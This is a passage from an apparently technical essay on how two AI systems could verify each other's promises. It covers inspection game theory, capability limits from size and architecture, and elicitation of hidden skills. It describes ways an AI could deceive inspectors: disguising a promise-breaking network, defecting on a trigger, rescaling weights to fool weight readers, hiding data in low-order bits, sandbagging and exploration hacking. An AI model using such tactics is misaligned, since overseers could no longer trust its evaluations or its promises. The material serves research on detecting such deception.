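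B has undetectable deviations if, for every program it might submit, every belief it might receive about A and every action it might want to take, there is a replacement program that

1. gives A's program exactly the same belief as the original did, and
2. takes the desired action when it receives that belief about A.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria (those in which neither player picks its program at random) are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. If both programs cooperated, B could replace its program with one that defects but looks the same to A's program. A's program would receive the same belief as before and still cooperate, so B would receive 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

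In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation fails if even one player can deviate without being detected. Suppose only B can. The same argument shows that B must be making its best reply to whatever A does, so B defects. A would rather defect than cooperate with a defector, and it can always submit a program that defects. The same holds with the roles reversed, so if A inspects B but B learns nothing about A, the inspection can't support cooperation unless something else binds A to its promise.

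Mutual cooperation requires only that no defecting program would look the same under inspection as the one B submits, so the inspection doesn't have to identify B's program exactly. A needs to find a property that some promise-keeping networks have and no promise-breaking network has. Many honest networks might lack this property, but B could still submit one that has it. Readings from a probe on 500 listed questions would not be enough if another network could produce the same readings and break the promise on some other occasion.

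### Eight programs under partial transparency

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using a library of eight programs. The library contains a program that always cooperates, one that always defects, DUPOC, CUPOD, and four programs that simulate the opponent against fixed programs and act on the result. TitForTatBot, for example, does whatever the opponent would do against a program that always cooperates.

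The experiment included a simulation of populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Under full transparency, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. DUPOC was present in all of them at the end, and this library has no fully cooperative equilibrium without it. The result depends somewhat on the library. When Duclaux and colleagues added one program that defects only against DUPOC and another that defects only against CUPOD, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

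Under partial transparency, a program checks whether it would cooperate with each opponent that its belief allows. It then cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call caution. At a caution of 0.8, for instance, the program must be at least 80% sure that it faces one of those opponents.

The experiment used behavioural signals, which make it hard to distinguish opponents that act alike against the rest of the library, and syntactic signals, which make it hard to distinguish opponents with similar code. The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits, so a level of 0.48 corresponds to about 1.4 bits.

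The table gives the lowest tested transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. Code similarity supports cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural similarity does when programs are less cautious, but the reverse is true when they are more cautious.

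Two features of the experiment limit what these thresholds mean. The first is that the programs use their beliefs in a simple way. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight programs produces a different belief, so a cleverer program could in principle work out exactly which opponent it faces. By the definition above, neither player has undetectable deviations, yet mutual defection is still usually the only equilibrium outcome below the threshold. The thresholds therefore measure how much information these programs need, and other programs might cooperate with less. The experiment also shows that an informative signal can sustain an agreement only if the parties' policies respond to it.

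The second limitation comes from an unsolved problem in logic. DUPOC's results against two of the other programs depend on whether certain true statements have proofs short enough for DUPOC to find, and the table assumes that they don't. If they do, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but at higher levels of caution there is no single threshold, because cooperative equilibria appear at some low levels of transparency, disappear, and then return at higher ones.

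### From toy programs to neural networks

The experiment leaves out most of what would make B hard to inspect. Its library has eight members, and Duclaux and colleagues know how nearly every pair behaves. Nobody has a comparable list for neural networks, and slightly different weights can give a different network. The signals are also accurate by construction, and nobody designed any of the eight programs to resemble a cooperator while defecting. A real violator would try to do that, and its developer could search a vast number of networks for one that passes inspection.

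Formally proving how a program will behave is difficult even for toy programs. Duclaux and colleagues describe DUPOC's search as finite but computationally impractical, so they proved what the programs would do instead of running them. Their machine-checked theory has about 159,000 lines, but nine of the 78 pairings in a larger library of twelve programs still depend on the unsolved problem about proof lengths. A proof about what a large language model will do over a whole term is much further away. Duclaux and colleagues expect interpretability tools to help by identifying parts of a model's computation that other agents can reason about.

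The argument about undetectable deviations does carry over from programs to networks, because it doesn't depend on how the players work. If every promise-keeping network that B could submit has a promise-breaking counterpart that A's inspection can't distinguish from it, the inspection gives B no reason to keep the promise.

### How reliable the inspection has to be

Real inspections usually flag some violators and some honest subjects, at the rates d and f, rather than sorting networks into those that look identical and those that don't. *Translucent Players* (2014) offers a starting point for this case. It assumes that one player's change of plan may leak to the other, whereas standard game theory assumes that players are opaque, so a change of plan has no effect on what the others do. The paper uses this assumption to explain why people cooperate in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. An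 inspection deliberately creates such a leak.

The condition below is an original derivation from the four payoffs, not a published result. Suppose that A cooperates unless its inspection of B raises a flag, and that B knows this rule but doesn't learn the result of the inspection. If B is honest, A's inspection flags it with probability f. B then receives S, and otherwise it receives R. If B is a violator, the inspection flags it with probability d. B then receives P, and otherwise it receives T. The expected payoffs are:

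Honest: (1 − f)R + fS

Violator: (1 − d)T + dP

Honesty pays when the first is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

d(T − P) − f(R − S) ≥ T − R.

The right-hand side is B's gain from cheating a partner that cooperates. The first term on the left is B's expected loss from being caught by the inspection, and the second is an honest B's loss from false alarms.

With A and B's payoffs, the condition becomes 3d − 3f ≥ 1, or d − f ≥ 1/3. So the inspection must flag violators at least 33⅓ percentage points more often than honest subjects. If the two rates are equal, the flag carries no information and the condition fails, which is consistent with the theorem about undetectable deviations.

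A better inspection can sustain the agreement under greater temptation. Suppose that f = 0.05 and the payoffs other than T stay the same. An honest B expects 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85, and a violator expects (1 − d)T. B therefore has no incentive to violate as long as T is no more than 1.85/(1 − d).

| Share of violators flagged (d) | Highest T at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.1 |
| 0.60 | 4.6 |
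| 0.90 | 18.5 |
| 0.95 | 37 |
| 0.99 | 185 |

The first row matches the example of prepared violators, 60% of whom passed the test. There, a pass raised the probability that B was honest only from 0.50 to about 0.61. Yet when T = 3, the same test is just strong enough to make honesty the better choice, with an expected payoff of 1.85 against 1.80 for violating. A test can deter violations even when a pass is weak evidence of honesty, because the probability calculation takes the share of violators as given, whereas deterrence depends on whether B would gain by violating. But a slightly higher temptation or a slightly better disguise would remove this small margin.

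Inspection can deter a violation only if whoever chooses whether to violate knows, when choosing, that an inspection is coming. If training has already fixed B's weights, B's developer made that choice before the inspection, or B did if it controls its own training. If B became a violator by accident, without anyone weighing the payoffs, it will not become honest just because the inequality holds, so A has to rely on the probability calculation instead.

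A violator will also choose whichever disguise works best, so d has to be the detection rate against the hardest-to-detect violator that B could realistically become. The condition must also hold separately for each kind of breach, which has its own T and d. As B's gain from cheating shrinks towards zero, T approaches R and the condition becomes d ≥ f(R − S)/(R − P), or d ≥ 0.075 when f = 0.05, so even trivial breaches must be detected some of the time. An inspection that detects major attacks 90% of the time but never detects small thefts gives B no reason to avoid small thefts.

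An honest B must also want to take part. If refusing the inspection leads to mutual defection, which gives B 0, B accepts as long as the harm from exposing its weights is less than its expected payoff of 1.85. False alarms reduce this payoff, and once their rate f rises above 2/3, an honest B would do better without the agreement, however good the inspection is at catching violators.

The assumption that B doesn't learn the result makes honesty harder to sustain. If an honest B found out that the inspection had flagged it, B could defect too and receive 0 instead of −1, which would relax the condition to 3d − 2f ≥ 1. But B would then also learn when it had passed. A network could use that message as a trigger, behaving well until it arrives and then breaking the promise, which might make violators harder to detect.

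### Making A's own rule credible

The calculation so far assumes that A will follow its rule, but B needs a reason to believe this. After a clean inspection, A still does better by defecting, since it would receive 3 instead of 2 if B is honest. A's threat to punish B after a flag is more credible, because defecting is in A's interest anyway. But A therefore gains from false flags, so it may be tempted to set the alarm level too low or invent a result. The parties could fix the test and alarm level in advance and have a third party confirm the outcome, which B would not learn until the term is over.

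In other agreements, B may instead doubt that A will carry out the punishment. Suppose a flag obliges A to end a trade that benefits both sides. If the inequality holds and everyone responds to it, every subject is honest, so every flag is a false alarm. A would then prefer to ignore the flag and keep trading. But if B expects A to do that, B no longer has a reason to stay honest.

Mutual inspection is one way to make A's rule credible. Suppose A and B inspect each other with the same rates d and f, errors in the two inspections are independent, and each AI cooperates unless its own inspection flags the other. If both are honest, each cooperates with probability 1 − f. Cooperating lowers an AI's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so each expects 3(1 − f) − (1 − f) = 2(1 − f). An AI that always defects expects 3(1 − d) from an honest partner. An honest AI therefore does at least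 as well as a defector when 3d − 2f ≥ 1. With f = 0.05, d must be at least 0.37, compared with 0.38 when only B is inspected.

However, each inspector now has the harder task of distinguishing a partner that defects only after a flag, which the agreement allows, from one that also defects without a flag. A claim about whether B will ever break into A's machines doesn't settle this, because B may be entitled to do so in some circumstances. The parties could simplify the task by agreeing on a response to flags that doesn't resemble a violation, such as ending the exchange of data.

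A capability bound (a claim that B cannot exceed a stated performance on a stated task) instead removes B's option to defect. If B cannot break into A's machines, B cannot obtain T by that route, and A doesn't have to make honesty more profitable than cheating. A's risk then depends on the chance that the bound is false and the damage B could do if it is.

But a bound on B doesn't reduce A's own temptation to defect. A still receives 3 instead of 2 by attacking a partner that can't strike back, so B has good reason to refuse a one-sided bound. If both AIs accept bounds that rule out every form of defection, mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome, and neither needs to know anything about the other's goals. Most bounds will rule out only some forms of defection. If B cannot break into A's machines but could still tamper with data that A downloads, the inequality applies to that remaining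 form of defection, with its own values of T and d.

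## Capability limits that follow from size and architecture

A can read the number of B's weights, the precision of each and the layout of the layers without interpreting anything. These facts alone set some upper limits on B's capabilities. The limits hold regardless of B's goals or how its developer trained it, so preparing for the inspection doesn't help a violator, and the detection rate for the stated claim is 1. However, a B that is too large will fail even if it would never misbehave.

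### What fits in the weights

A file of m bits has only 2^m possible values, so it can't distinguish more possibilities than that. *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks* (Friedland and Krell, 2018) applies this argument to networks that memorize random yes-or-no labels. A network can't reliably store more labels than there are bits in its weights, because that would require compressing random data without loss.

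Suppose one AI, A, needs to check whether another, B, has memorized a 10 GB archive of A's encryption keys. B has a billion parameters at 16 bits each, so its weights take up 2 GB. The keys are random, so B can't compress them, and its weights can hold at most a fifth of the archive. To establish this limit, A needs to know only the size of the weights file and of any code that comes with it, since the code could also contain data.

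Trained networks seem to use only part of the storage space in their weights. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on random sequences of 64 tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a sequence contained 64 × log₂(2,048) = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. A model that has memorized some of this data assigns higher probabilities to its tokens, which allows the data to be compressed into fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorized. As the datasets grew, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion parameters would store about 450 MB. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

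The 450 MB figure estimates what training achieves, so A can't use it as a ceiling. Morris and colleagues note that training may miss the best weights, so their method measures a lower bound on capacity. The result also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites 2 to 4 from earlier studies.

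*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) found that transformers stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on its larger sets of invented facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France). When only the learning rate and batch size were tuned, the number of parameters needed outside the embedding table (which stores one vector per token) grew roughly as N^1.5 for N facts. With wider tuning, it grew as about (log N)², and 4,617 of these parameters were enough for 49,920 facts. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters can hold at most about 148,000 bits, whereas the facts contain about 700,000. The embedding table, which has 99% of all the parameters, must hold most of the rest.

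A developer who wanted to smuggle data could write it directly into the least significant bits of the weights instead of training B on it. The data would barely affect B's behaviour there, and a separate program could read it out later. For a model prepared this way, the right figure is therefore 2 GB.

The size of B's file can rule out B holding large, incompressible data, but it is weak evidence about B's skills. An attack program of 10 kilobytes would take up one part in 200,000 of a 2 GB file. A also needs the file to apply the storage limit with confidence. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimates a hidden model's size from the facts it can recall, but B could look smaller by withholding facts.

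### What one pass can compute

A transformer processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that this limits a single pass to problems in the class TC⁰, assuming that the numbers inside the network have on the order of log n bits when the input has n tokens. TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in n. Each gate in a threshold circuit checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are 1. The theorem uses a "uniform" version of the class, in which a program with very little memory can generate the circuit for each n. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than practical models use.

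Several familiar problems probably lie outside TC⁰, but most of the exclusions depend on an unproved conjecture.

| Problem | One pass can't solve it in general if |
|---|---|
| Solving systems of linear equations | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether a given grammar (context-free) generates a given sentence | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula | TC⁰ ≠ NP |
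| Computing the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant | TC⁰ ≠ #P |
| Planning a sequence of actions to reach a goal | No conjecture needed |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and #P contains problems of counting solutions. The limit on planning doesn't depend on a conjecture, because general planning is PSPACE-complete and mathematicians have proved that PSPACE is larger than uniform TC⁰. The other limits depend on three conjectures that most complexity theorists believe.

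Even so, A can conclude very little about B from this table. Membership in TC⁰ depends on how fast circuits must grow as inputs grow, but B is a single network with a maximum input length. For any fixed length, some circuit solves the problem on every input, even if that circuit is an enormous lookup table. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) observe in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the theory covers inputs of any length, while real models have a fixed context window, for example 256,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that practical transformers may solve hard problems when inputs are short. Their results also rule out only exact solutions to every instance, and B might need to solve just one instance to get into A's machine.

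### A limit with B's dimensions in it

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) derives a limit for a single attention layer of definite size. Attention layers are the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each of the layer's H heads computes a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens.

The task is to combine two lookups. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people, then the profession of each of n possible mothers, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The proof divides the prompt among three people:

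1. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye know that the question is about John. Each can send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other.
2. Grace tells Xavier that John's mother is Helen.
3. Faye doesn't know that Xavier needs Helen's entry, so her message has to cover the whole list. If there are n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists, and she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. With a shorter message, at least two different lists would look the same to Xavier.
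4. A layer that solved the task would let Faye send less. Each head's output is one sum divided by another, and Faye can work out her share of both sums from her part of the prompt. Her share comes to d + 1 numbers per head, where d is the length of the head's output. At p bits per number, she sends H(d + 1)p bits in total.

If H(d + 1)p is less than n log₂ n, step 4 contradicts step 3, so the layer must sometimes be wrong. With 32 heads, outputs of length 128 and 16-bit numbers, Faye sends 66,048 bits, which is too few once the lists have about 5,340 names. With 10,000 names, the layer gets at least 17% of questions wrong, averaged over all possible lists and questions. The guaranteed minimum error rate never rises above one third, however long the lists are.

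This proof does not rely on a conjecture, and A can read H, d and p from the description of the architecture. But B has many layers, and Peng and colleagues only suspect that the weakness persists in deeper networks. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the communication argument by treating each layer as a round of messages, and shows that a longer chain of lookups is hard for a network with L layers. With more layers, the limit applies to longer chains.

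### Written intermediate steps

The limits on a single pass stop applying once B can read its own output, as language models normally do. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their formal model does not cover this case. In the example above, B could write "Helen" and then look up Helen's profession. However, Peng and colleagues prove that a single-layer model must write far more tokens to complete a long chain of lookups.

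The first three rows of the table below come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), and the last two from a survey, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

| Written steps for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little memory |
| Proportional to n | Every pattern that a finite-state machine can check, and nothing beyond the "context-sensitive" languages |
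| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

The result for P relies on a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a standard model of a general-purpose computer. The transformer needs a number of written steps roughly proportional to the machine's running time. Li and colleagues reached a related conclusion for transformers with fixed precision and a fixed number of layers. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes it, written steps let these networks solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

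These theorems show that suitable weights exist, though training might never find them. Even so, A can't rule out a task from B's shape alone if some weights of that shape could do it.

### Bounds computed from the weights

A can get a limit specific to B by calculating with B's actual weights, still without interpreting them. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every later number in the network. Suppose a toy network has inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and an output y above 0.7 would unlock a file.

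1. The hidden layer computes z₁ = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2, and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1.
2. ReLU units turn negative numbers into zero, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 1.
3. The output is y = h₂ − h₁. Combining the largest h₂ with the smallest h₁ gives an upper bound of 1 − 0 = 1.

This bound doesn't rule out unlocking the file, although the true maximum of y is 0. h₂ can reach 1 only when x₁ is 1, which makes h₁ at least 1 too, but intervals don't capture this dependence.

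Linear bound propagation keeps more of it by expressing each bound in terms of the inputs. Since z₁ is never negative, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂. Between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve for z₂ never rises above the straight line (z₂ + 1)/2. Therefore

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = ½ − ½x₁ − 1½x₂ ≤ ½.

This proves that no input in the range can unlock the file. Exact verification treats positive and negative z₂ as separate cases and would give the true maximum of 0, but it requires much more computation in large networks.

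Both methods are sound but incomplete, so a network that satisfies the claim may still fail the check. They also need little compute. Interval propagation, for example, takes roughly as much as running the network twice. A bound over all inputs also covers hidden triggers, because a trigger is itself an input.

The bounds get looser with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the general rule that the error after a layer is at most K times the error before it, plus any error the layer adds, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a difference between two inputs. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, an initial error could grow by a factor of 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Real errors may largely cancel out, but a worst-case proof can't rely on that.

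### Shorter proofs from a better understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether understanding how a network works leads to better bounds on its performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to name the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy and all worked similarly. Each network attended mostly to the largest number, with attention rising by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in a number's value, and copied that number to the output.

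Each proof combines a calculation on a network's weights with a general theorem. The theorem guarantees that, for any network of this type, the calculated figure never exceeds the network's true accuracy, so the figure is a proven minimum. The calculation assumes the worst possible value for any part of the network that the proof doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic it requires, and compared 102 proof strategies.

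| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 64⁴ (16.8 million) inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every such sequence by assuming the worst about groups of them | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The middle strategy needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first. It relies on the fact that if one of these networks gives the right answer on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. Shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations, and some of these proved an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the assumed explanation more closely.

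Compounding errors were the main obstacle here too. When Gross and colleagues approximated four matrices separately, each approximation was good, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the resulting bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why errors in a network don't build up.

### From a floor to a ceiling

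These proofs give a lower bound on a network's accuracy, which is what a customer would want to know, but A needs an upper bound on B's performance. The general theorem in Gross and colleagues' framework works for any score, so an inspector could use B's error rate. Proving that B fails at least 99% of the time would cap its success rate at 1%.

To prove an upper bound on B's performance, the inspector must assume that the unexplained parts of B take the values that help B most. If the inspector understands almost nothing about B, those values probably give perfect performance, and the bound is 100%. To prove a tighter bound, the inspector has to explain enough of the network to show why it fails. Gross and colleagues proved only lower bounds, for networks that had learned their task almost perfectly.

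The framework also bounds averages, so a proven success rate of at most 0.1% over 16.8 million inputs would still allow almost 16,800 successes. The score needs a formal definition, which is easy to write when the task is naming the largest of four numbers. For breaking into a computer, the definition would require a mathematical model of the computer and of every exchange B might have with it.

Gross and colleagues' networks have only about 8,300 parameters, and results for larger models have been weaker. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* shows how to construct a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers as combinations of shared features. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, this gives informative bounds within individual layers but none for the whole model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies separate blocks of TinyLlama,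 a 1.1-billion-parameter language model. Its bound for the whole network depends on assumptions about how much each block amplifies differences between inputs, and it doesn't claim a guarantee for all inputs. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports usable figures for error growth in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but these concern errors introduced by compression, not what the model can do. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still described proof and verification methods as working only on small models.

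A developer can make proofs about a network much easier by designing the network to be verified. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes networks that a language model writes from a specification, without training. Their weights are small integers or short binary fractions, so exact certificates are easy to compute. Developers can't currently build all of B this way, but A and B might use such a network for a narrow shared component.

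### Predictions from weight statistics

An inspector could also train a second network to predict a subject's properties from its weights. Much of the research on this method predicts test performance or training settings for small image networks. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, tried a harder task. He took an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters, reset the last 400,000, and retrained them to recognize one of 1,000 kinds of object. After doing this 60,000 times, he trained a transformer with 400 million parameters to identify the object from the retrained weights. It was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

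The reader was less accurate on slightly different networks. For networks trained to recognize two kinds of object, both appeared among its top ten guesses only 8.1% of the time. Atkinson also shuffled neurons without moving their connections to match, which scrambles a network's behaviour but barely changes simple statistics of its weights. The reader did worse on these networks, but still much better than chance when one layer was shuffled. It therefore relied partly on the statistics and partly on something closer to what the network does.

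Such a reader gives A a correlation that holds for networks like the ones the reader was trained on, and a prepared B could make itself unlike those networks. For example, B's developer could multiply a ReLU unit's bias and incoming weights by 10, then divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network would compute the same function with different weight statistics. The reader might then predict that B was bad at hacking, even though B's ability to hack hadn't changed. A could still use the predictions to decide which subjects to examine more closely.

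### Tools, outside memory and copies

The bounds so far apply to B's network, while A's promise covers what B can do with everything it has access to. The difference is clearest for storage, since a 2 GB network connected to a 1 TB disk can look up the 10 GB archive that its weights cannot hold. Identical copies of B store no more in their weights than one copy does, but a thousand copies fine-tuned on different data could store up to 2 TB in total. Even identical copies can each have a different document in their prompts.

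Tools also let B get around the limits on what it can compute in a single pass. B doesn't have to solve a hard logical formula itself if it can copy the formula into a solver and read the answer. A ban on writing intermediate steps also fails if copies of B can exchange messages. For example, one copy can find the name of John's mother and send it to another, which finds her profession. The messages then serve as the written steps, so a cap on steps would have to count everything the copies send each other.

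A ceiling on B's chance of success per attempt limits B less as the number of attempts grows. Suppose A has proved that each attempt succeeds with probability at most 0.1%. Over 1,000 attempts, adding the probabilities gives a ceiling of 100% on the chance of at least one success, which is no limit. If the attempts were independent, that chance could be as high as 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Copies of B that share what they learn could do better, since each would receive inputs that the proof may not have covered.

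Bounds on B's output over all possible inputs hold in more situations. If A could prove that no input makes B issue a particular command, the proof would still hold when B used tools or worked with copies, because search results and messages are also inputs to B. The proof would also cover every copy with the same weights. But B might reach the same result through a different series of commands, or have another program issue the forbidden one.

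## Capability limits estimated by trying to draw a capability out

A can't tell from B's size and architecture whether B can break into a machine like A's. A could learn more by trying hard to make a copy of B succeed, perhaps with better prompts, extra tools and further training. The elicited ceiling is the best score that any method reached on a task within a stated budget of data, computing power and skill.

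The best score A gets from B is a minimum for what B can do. A can use it to estimate B's limit, but failing to get a higher score doesn't prove that B can't reach one, so A has to state how hard it searched. For example, others can check a report that B scored at most 10% after specialists spent $1 million on fine-tuning it. The claim that B cannot score above 10% would be A's inference from that result.

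*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to typical inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it respond well. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, so a model that translates French words only when given a dictionary doesn't possess that skill. The prompt that reveals a capability may be hard to find.

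With B's weights, A can fine-tune a copy of B instead of searching for a prompt that draws the capability out. In supervised fine-tuning, A trains the copy on worked examples of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the copy attempts the task and training reinforces whatever scores well. Either method may teach the copy something new as well as reveal what B could already do. B's own weights stay fixed during the agreement, so anything the copy newly learned could make A's estimate of B's limit too high. That error protects A, but it might cause an honest B to fail the test.

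### Models trained to hide a skill

Sandbagging is deliberately performing below one's ability on an evaluation. To measure how well testers can overcome it, researchers need models with a hidden skill that they can verify. Greenblatt and colleagues trained such models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skill without the password. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters.

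| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| One correct worked example, for tasks with long answers | Often most of the hidden performance |
| A few hundred correct examples, for multiple-choice questions | Most of the hidden performance |
| Correct examples from only one subject or level of difficulty | Usually as much as with examples from the whole range |
| Examples from a weaker model, which were often wrong | More than the weaker model could do, but often much less than the hidden performance |
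| No examples, only a way to score attempts | Most of the performance on some tasks, but only if the model's visible attempts were good enough to build on |

The last two rows matter most if B's hidden skill exceeds A's own, because A may then have no good examples to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether the skills were easy to recover only because the models had learned to hide them late in training. They trained small, 18-million-parameter models to hide a skill from the start. Recovering it took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

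*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared several methods for recovering hidden skills. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover them, but steering (changing a model's activations while it runs) could not. *Reference-Grafting* reports that a different form of steering matches fine-tuning on password-locked models. The settings that worked for a skill hidden by training did not carry over to one hidden by instructions in the prompt. Because steering doesn't change the weights, it might give A an upper estimate closer to what B can do as it stands.

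Testers may also be able to draw out a capability when they can't fully judge the answers. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues tested models trained to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably recovered the models' performance, even with weak supervision.

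These results are more informative when the test models are hard to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success against an easy model shows only that the model was weak. Failure can also mislead, since a model that keeps scoring low may have lost the skill while learning to hide it. Researchers have begun to build harder test models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses one whose internal representations change along with its answers when the password is missing.

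### Telling a weak model from one that is holding back

The researchers in these experiments knew that each model was hiding something, but A would not know this about B. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied this harder problem at the UK AI Security Institute in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging and three were honest, although some of the honest ones had odd but harmless habits. The testers had the weights but at first were not allowed to train the models.

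| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 160 person-hours | 80 person-hours |
| Sandbagging models identified | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly suspected | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Correct verdicts | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Five models are far too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate either. Taken at face value, the second column gives a detection rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 67%, which are far from good enough for A and B's agreement.

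Before they could train the models, the testers relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. After reading the transcripts, they were confident that one of the two sandbagging models was safe to deploy. Prompts were no more reliable, because some raised the scores of honest models as much as those of sandbagging ones. One honest model was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, and the testers took some of its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

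Fine-tuning on one correct example of a task worked much better and recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models. During the game, the testers ran out of time before trying it on the only task where the second model held back. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, the model's score rose by 35 percentage points. Supplying the model's password raised the score by only 13 points, so the training had probably also taught it something new.

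Training sometimes improved honest models' scores too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and several reached almost 100% at noughts and crosses. Their opponent always replied the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the example. A rise in score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

A can estimate an elicited ceiling without knowing why the score rose. If B's copy stays below the agreed limit after thorough training, it matters little whether B was holding back before. A false alarm can occur only if training pushes an honest subject's copy over the limit.

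A score well below chance is another warning sign, and it takes less work to check for. The idea comes from clinical tests for faked impairment. A subject that doesn't know the answers to 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right by guessing, and would score 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low suggests that the subject knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for this pattern in small language models told to underperform, but found that they favoured certain answer positions instead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a capable enough model could also imitate the answer pattern of a weaker one. A very low score is therefore useful evidence that B is underperforming on purpose, but a score near 25 doesn't rule that out.

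### Holding back during training

A capable subject might also underperform while A is training it. Reinforcement learning is the more vulnerable of the two methods because it can strengthen only the good answers a model produces. If B's copy never seriously attempts a break-in, there is nothing to strengthen. Exploration hacking is when a model deliberately changes what it tries in order to influence the outcome of training.

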